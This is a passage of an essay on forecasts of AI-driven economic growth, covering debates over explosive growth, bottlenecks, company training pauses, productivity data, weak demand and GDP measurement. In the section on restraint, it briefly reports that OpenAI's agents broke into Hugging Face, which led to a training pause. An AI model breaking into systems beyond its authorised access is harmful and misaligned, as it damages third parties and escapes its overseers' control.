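Clancy and Besiroglu considered a stricter question, whether growth would become explosive once AI could do most or all of the work that people do now. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least ten years. A decade at that rate would equal some 90 years of ordinary growth. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

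Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI in different places, and doubts that any single obstacle would be enough. Many American states make car companies sell through dealers. Builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, drug companies need trials, and lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Elsewhere the limit might be raw materials, training data or the time a crop takes to grow. Some extra intelligence would cancel out, as when rival advertisers or political parties each hire a better AI. The output of sectors without obstacles would become so cheap that it made up little of GDP.

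Besiroglu replied that companies had to reorganise around each past machine, but would need to reorganise much less for a system that could do everything a person does. He also argued that an economy delayed by slow experiments could run hundreds of them at once. By the end he had widened his range to between 25 and 75 percent, because so many points remained unsettled.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a view close to Clancy's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Better models speed up the first step, but organisations, laws and habits limit the last. Electric motors took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes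 are dangerous, partly because people will reasonably demand proof that a system works in their own hospital, for example, and not just on a benchmark.

Electric motors are a good comparison for a tool that people have to learn and fit into existing work. They are a less useful one for a machine that can do the existing job unchanged, which is the case Besiroglu has in mind. An AI that could read a company's manuals and answer its telephones would not need a new building, but customers, insurers and managers would still have to trust it, and that could take years.

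Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since early 2025 that the least efficient parts of the economy, including much of government, education and health care, will adopt AI slowly and make up a growing share of GDP. His guess, which does not come from a model, is that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. That would leave a country about 28 percent richer after 50 years than it would otherwise be, so AI could be a very important technology even if adoption is slow.

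All of these forecasts depend on how much AI can do. Cowen, like Narayanan and Kapoor, mostly describes AI spreading through an economy that people still run, while Besiroglu describes one in which people are no longer needed. Much of the apparent disagreement would disappear if each side forecast growth for the same level of automation. Clancy and Besiroglu did this, but their forecasts still differed widely.

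### If institutions gave way

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a response to Erdil and Besiroglu, that growth fast enough to overwhelm today's institutions might have to replace them. He points out that China's growth of 10 percent a year started from a much lower level of income. By analogy, a person can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600 in the same time. He thinks anyone who expects growth to break through regulation is in effect forecasting massive violations of property rights and a change of regime.

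This is a good point about what people might lose to very fast growth, but it does not show that such growth is impossible. Governments took land for railways and motorways from owners who did not want to sell, and China moved very large numbers of people to build its cities and dams. A government that feared falling behind a rival might do the same for power plants. Whether people should accept that is a separate question from whether it would raise output.

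Hammond also gives an economic reason to doubt sustained growth of 30 percent. People are the final customers, and they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy things. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, he argues, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. That limits growth eventually, but investment is also spending, and China has invested more than 40 percent of its output for many years. He still expects AI to speed up growth considerably for a time, as each industry adopts it, before growth slows again.

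Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a darker way for politics to stop a take-off, which he presents as an unlikely extreme. In this scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up large parts of the economy, such as energy and logistics, and become entangled with the security services. Once the rich no longer need other people as workers or soldiers, they have little reason to pay for schools or welfare. People who cannot compete with machines stop learning skills, and human productivity collapses. He warns that GDP could shrink dramatically.

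In Carvalho's account, the harm comes from too few limits on powerful companies, whereas Dourado is concerned with too many limits on everyone. The first step in Carvalho's account is also evidence against Dourado's second premise, because it shows how rules could change quickly for one favoured industry. Carvalho's claim that GDP might shrink is harder to accept. If machines did displaced people's work more cheaply, measured output should rise even if most people got none of it. Output could fall if unrest destroyed property, or if the owners of the machines wanted only a few goods for themselves. Extreme inequality does not depend on output falling, and it seems the more plausible part of his warning.

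### Restraint chosen for safety

Nobody planned the total effect of zoning, licences and trial rules on growth, whereas supporters of deliberate restraint accept slower progress to avoid a disaster. A pause in training also limits the feedback loop that makes AI better, while housing rules limit what people can do with AI.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses are exceptions to Carvalho's January 2025 prediction that nobody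 would halt AI development deliberately, though each involved one company and the August pause lasted only weeks.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators be placed inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress and that countries cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force and concerns how companies supervise their work more than how fast they do it. In the same week, President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI.

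A pause by one company slows the most advanced AI only if its rivals are some distance behind. If a competitor is a month behind, a two-week pause changes very little, and a year-long one mostly changes who leads. This is why Amodei asks for coordination, and Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about global agreement applies best here. Regular pauses by all the leading companies would matter more. If they all stopped for two weeks every quarter, they would lose about 15 percent of their research time.

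A short delay to AI would reduce output only modestly, even if AI turns out to be extremely valuable. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. Starting that growth one year later would leave output about 7 percent lower at every later date than without the delay, and starting it two weeks later would leave output about 0.3 percent lower. Suppose also that a delay would lower the risk of a disaster that halves output. To be worthwhile, a two-week delay would have to lower that risk by about 0.6 percentage points, and a one-year delay by about 15 points. Nobody can estimate such changes in risk with much confidence, but a much smaller reduction in risk is clearly enough to justify a short pause than a long one.

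Developers might also make up part of the lost time. If chip factories kept running during a six-month pause, and computing power were tripling every year, developers would have about 1.7 times as much computing power when they resumed as when they stopped. This would reduce the economic cost of the pause. It would also make the first advance after the pause larger, which is a disadvantage if the pause was meant to give people time to test each new system before the next one arrived.

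## Forecasts and measurements so far

Generative AI, which writes text and code, has been widely used for about four years, so economists can start to compare forecasts of its effect on growth with data. The forecasts differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because forecasters disagree about how much work AI will do and how soon firms will use it.

### From 0.07 points to 15 percent

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Under a standard rule called Hulten's theorem, the gain from a small cost saving equals the affected share of all costs multiplied by the percentage saved. Acemoglu thinks AI can affect only about 5 percent of output, which implies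 an average saving of about 14 percent on that work. AI Frontiers explains that he sets the limit low because AI learns fastest where someone can easily check the result, and results are harder to check in work such as teaching teenagers or diagnosing a cough.

The estimate depends heavily on the 5 percent figure. If AI affected a third of output, which is Jones and Tonetti's figure for cognitive work, and cut the cost of that work by 30 percent, the same rule would give about 1 percentage point a year. Five percent now looks low as a measure of what AI can do, though firms may not yet be using it for much more than that.

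Official forecasts are also low. *AI's phony war?*, published by Faster, Please!, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project US growth below 2 percent a year for the next decade. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, thinks AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth if countries prepare for it, according to *AI has potential to lift global growth by half a percentage point* in The Straits Times.

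*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, using a task-based model with σ at one half. The scenarios differ in how much cognitive work AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it helps and how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Even in the extreme scenario, research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks still hold laboratories back and new ideas have only four years to accumulate. The model omits advances in robotics and most of the feedback from research to further automation, which biases its growth estimates downward, but it also omits weak demand, financial crises and catastrophes, which biases them upward.

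Some people in the industry expect much more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Dario Amodei, who forecasts growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecasts 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

| Forecast | Growth | Main assumption |
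|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points a year | AI affects about 5% of output |
| Georgieva, for the world | up to +0.5 points a year | Countries prepare and get access |
| Anthropic, modest | 2.4% in 2030 | AI matters about as much as the internet did |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | AI improves very fast, the economy more slowly |
| Anthropic, substantial | 5.4% in 2030 | AI can do half of knowledge work, but firms use it for only part of that |
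| Amodei | 10–15% a year | AI becomes far more capable and spreads quickly |
| Anthropic, extreme | 15.4% in 2030 | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work |

The descriptions of the modest and substantial scenarios come from Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. By 2030, output is 1.6 percent above its path without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. A 32 percent gain over four years averages about 7 extra percentage points of growth a year, so the 15.4 percent is the growth rate at the end of the period, not the average.

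Another way to forecast growth is to ask how large a boom would justify AI firms' spending. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises one such forecast, which estimates that the five largest data-centre companies will spend $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, up from about $380 billion in 2025. Its model implies that average growth rises from 2 to 7 percent. But this spending shows only what firms hope for or fear missing, and firms can be wrong, as telephone companies were when they overbuilt badly in the 1990s. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, instead modelled AI investment and automation, and found that growth surged more easily than they had expected.

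Economists and AI specialists may disagree less than their public statements suggest. Faster, Please! reports that when both groups had to make forecasts, the divide "mostly vanishes—except where it matters most". Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks and how widely people would use it. With the median answers as inputs, the model projected output 8 percent higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects public expectations and is weak evidence that they are right.

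### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, and that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive growth in output. They argue that five things would all have to happen for growth to reach 10 percent within 10 to 15 years:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, and do not shift their spending to work that machines can't fully do or to scarce physical inputs.
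3. Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology grows explosively.

The first assumption is demanding because, in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth of 10 percent requires machines to take over about 7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, four times the past rate.

The economist Luis Garicano argues in DT Next's *Broken Doomsday* that most jobs are "messy", meaning that the tasks AI can do are hard to separate from the rest. A family doctor can't simply leave a diagnosis to a machine, because she has to understand it to explain it and take responsibility for it. Garicano notes that the number of American computer programmers, who mainly write code, fell 30 percent between May 2022 and May 2025, while the number of software developers, who also work out what users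 need, rose 10 percent. Employers may have relabelled some jobs, but the pattern is what we would expect if he is right.

The last two assumptions don't seem strictly necessary. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no help from faster research, and Binder's automated factories could multiply quickly with today's technology. Cyberattacks would have to destroy a great deal of output every year to cancel 15 percent growth, although an attack on an essential system such as payments might do so for a time. So the list is better read as five things that could go wrong than as strict requirements.

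Even so, if each of the five had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, all five would happen only about a third of the time. They are probably not independent, since an AI good enough to automate most work would also be good at research, which makes all five more likely to happen together.

Moll and Imas suggest choosing a future income level first and then working out the growth rate needed to reach it. Doubling incomes in 15 years takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling would take 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise would take 25 percent. Most people who imagine a very prosperous 2041 are therefore imagining single-digit annual growth.

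Moll and Imas think AI insiders expect more mainly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. This explanation is plausible for people at companies where AI writes most of the code. Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. These are reasons to check the insiders' forecasts carefully, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong.

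### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet money on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The other side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, wins if US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The comparison is with a peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 percent.

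The bet tests a slightly different claim from the essay's. Growth of 12 percent a year from 2030 would refute the essay, but Moll would still win the bet. He might win even if growth in 2030 matched Anthropic's extreme scenario, because output per person would grow about 14.8 percent if the population grew 0.5 percent that year.

### Who would buy the output

Most growth models ignore weak demand, the third item on Moll and Imas's list. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to ten owners. If machines take over only the fishing, the workers move to coconuts and everyone is better off. If machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing, and the owners already have all the fish and coconuts they want. Output falls to 200 units a day, although the machines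 could make 10,000.

His model for a whole economy is

Y = c / (1 − m)

where c is what people spend regardless of their income, and m is the fraction they spend of each extra dollar of income. Workers spend 90 cents of it and owners 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of income, m is 0.62, and with c at 38 output is 100. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, m falls to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise c only to 40, because people want only so much of each, and output drops to about 52.

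The model assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. If those savings were invested, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep output from falling, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Binder's automated economy would reinvest at least half its output, so whether investment could prevent the fall depends on whether building more machines stays profitable. Imas concludes that output would probably not shrink, because people keep finding new things to want, automation takes time, and governments could give everyone a share of capital income, as Alaska does with its oil fund. But he thinks weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of forecasts.

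In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, and that a technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem cheaply. Buying an hour of good reading light took three hours of labour in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, though the economy couldn't work without either. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, and value to move to trust and human relationships.

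This is a convincing account of why the AI industry itself might end up small. It is less convincing as an argument that growth will be limited, because electricity made many other industries possible while its own share of the economy stayed low. If machines could also meet the new needs, growth could continue, so Coyle's argument depends on people continuing to want things that only other people can provide.

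### What the productivity figures show

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2007 and has averaged 1.6 percent growth since, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* estimates growth of about 1.9 percent for 2025, better than the recent average but not unusual.

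Some of that growth may come from people and machines working harder. A waiter who serves 20 tables an hour on a busy night instead of 15 looks a third more productive, although nothing about the restaurant has improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusts for this. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey contrasts a raw figure of 1.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025 with an adjusted figure of 0.2 percent. The two aren't directly comparable, because the raw figure is one quarter's growth converted to an annual rate, while the adjusted one compares the quarter with a year earlier. Mint describes the San Francisco measure as removing the effect of investment, which would bring it closer to TFP than to output per hour. Official TFP growth, which doesn't adjust for effort, was 0.8 percent in 2025.

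Average output per worker can also rise because the mix of workers changes. If 2 percent of workers leave, and each produced half the average, output per worker rises about 1 percent with no new technology. Mint suggests that tighter immigration policy had this kind of effect in 2025 by removing workers from farming and construction.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly completed in June, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. The Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks a small gain has started to appear, but says you have to "squint" to see it.

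AI investment is easier to detect in GDP than productivity gains from AI, but it isn't evidence of those gains. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the extra spending caused by higher share prices brings the total to 0.6 percent. He warns that these estimates come from a single model, and that the gain could reverse if share prices fell.

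Furman's account also makes weak demand an unlikely explanation for the small gains so far. He describes an economy with full employment and inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so spending was already high before the AI boom added to it.

### Who uses AI, and how much

In the Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures available by August 2026. Mint cites an estimate that 41 percent of workers use generative AI at work. Both figures can be right, because big firms employ many people and staff can use a chatbot without their employer counting it. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

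Light use of AI brings small gains. If 41 percent of workers use AI for a tenth of their hours, and it makes those hours 25 percent more productive, total productivity rises by about 1 percent. Spread over three years, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the data.

Executives often report much larger gains. Brown reports that at the Federal Reserve's November conference, the head of the lender Affirm claimed that AI had made its engineers five times as productive. The head of the payments company Stripe said that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier. Both are technology companies that chose what to mention, and Stripe's increase may come from winning customers from rivals.

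McKinsey's broader survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year before, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Competition could explain part of this, since a firm whose rivals also cut costs may have to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices instead of keeping them as profit.

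### Where the gains stop

Software is the best place to follow a gain from the worker to the customer, because each step leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that the amount of work they merged into shared programs doubled.

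| Step | Change with AI | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | up to +180% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Work merged | about +100% | He and colleagues |
| Releases | +30% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Downloads | no matching rise | Demirer and colleagues |

The studies cover different developers, so the table isn't a single chain, but the gain seems to shrink at each step towards the user.

Essential tasks that AI has not taken over could explain why releases have risen less than coding. In the weak-link formula with a σ of one half, a 2.8-fold rise in coding produces a 1.3-fold rise in releases if coding makes up 36 percent of the cost of a release. The rest of the cost might come from deciding what to build, testing and fixing. With that share, even unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. This calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate, because it pairs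 the largest coding gain with the figure for releases.

Slow reorganisation could also explain these numbers. Firms may still have review meetings and release schedules designed for when they produced less code, and they could change them. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the gains will appear only when companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it. That claim is too strong for productivity, since a firm that makes the same output with fewer hours is already more productive. It is more plausible for GDP, which doesn't rise until the displaced workers produce something else.

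Flat downloads look more like a shortage of demand, since people have limited time for new programs however many developers publish. Some of the extra releases may also be worse than existing programs or serve very few users, which would be a quality problem instead.

The results outside software depend on how easily someone can check the work. Frey points to a study in which an AI assistant raised customer-support productivity by about 14 percent, with the largest gains for beginners. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed programmers by about 19 percent, partly because they had to review and correct what it wrote. Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax". Both results fit the theory that checking is hard to automate, but the doubling found by He and colleagues suggests that this extra work has since decreased, at least in programming.

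### What GDP leaves out

GDP can miss some of AI's benefits. If someone uses a free chatbot to draft a letter instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP falls by $300 although the person still has the letter. Korinek and colleagues leave such household use out of their model because it lies largely outside GDP. Statisticians also struggle to measure changes in quality. When a $20 subscription improves a great deal at the same price, real output should rise, but measured output rises only if the price index records the improvement.

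Real GDP also weights each product by its share of spending. If output of a product that accounts for 1 percent of spending doubles, GDP rises by about 1 percent. If the product's price then falls so far that its share drops to 0.1 percent, the next doubling adds only about 0.1 percent. Coyle's cheap light contributes little to measured growth for this reason, however useful it is. This weighting is reasonable because people value an extra unit less when they already have plenty, but very large gains in one area can therefore leave GDP almost unchanged.

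A firm that spends a year training staff and rebuilding its records around AI pays for the work immediately, but the statistics mostly don't count what it has built as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low during the reorganisation and too high once the benefits arrive.

The benefits of AI that GDP leaves out are unlikely to be large enough to amount to a boom. If 100 million Americans each got $1,000 a year of free value from AI, the total would be $100 billion, or about 0.3 percent of US GDP. That would be comparable to the measured effect of building data centres, but far too small to raise growth from 2 percent to 10 percent.

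### Delay or a lasting limit

The data so far fit both a slow start and a permanently small effect. Korinek and colleagues find that the small labour market changes to date fit either their modest scenario or the beginning of their extreme one. Almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. Jones and Tonetti's long-run cases are even harder to tell apart, because they look alike for decades.

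The larger AI's effect on growth, the sooner it could be detected. Annual growth varies so much that a lasting rise of 0.4 percentage points, as in the modest scenario, would take roughly a century to establish from growth figures alone. The substantial scenario's 3.4 extra points would be detectable after about two years. Elon Musk's guess, reported in The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*, can be checked when the 2027 figures come out, but a single year of 4 percent growth would be weak evidence that AI was the cause, since the US has had such years without AI.

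Firm-level data could show sooner what is limiting the gains from AI. If the problem is slow reorganisation, firms that adopted AI early should keep pulling ahead of similar firms that adopted later, and software releases should start to catch up with coding. If some tasks resist automation, even the early adopters' gains should level off, while pay and hiring rise for the people who do those tasks. If demand is the limit, firms should be able to produce more than they can sell, and prices and investment should fall. None of these signs is conclusive by itself. For example, better-run firms tend to adopt new tools first and would probably have pulled ahead anyway.
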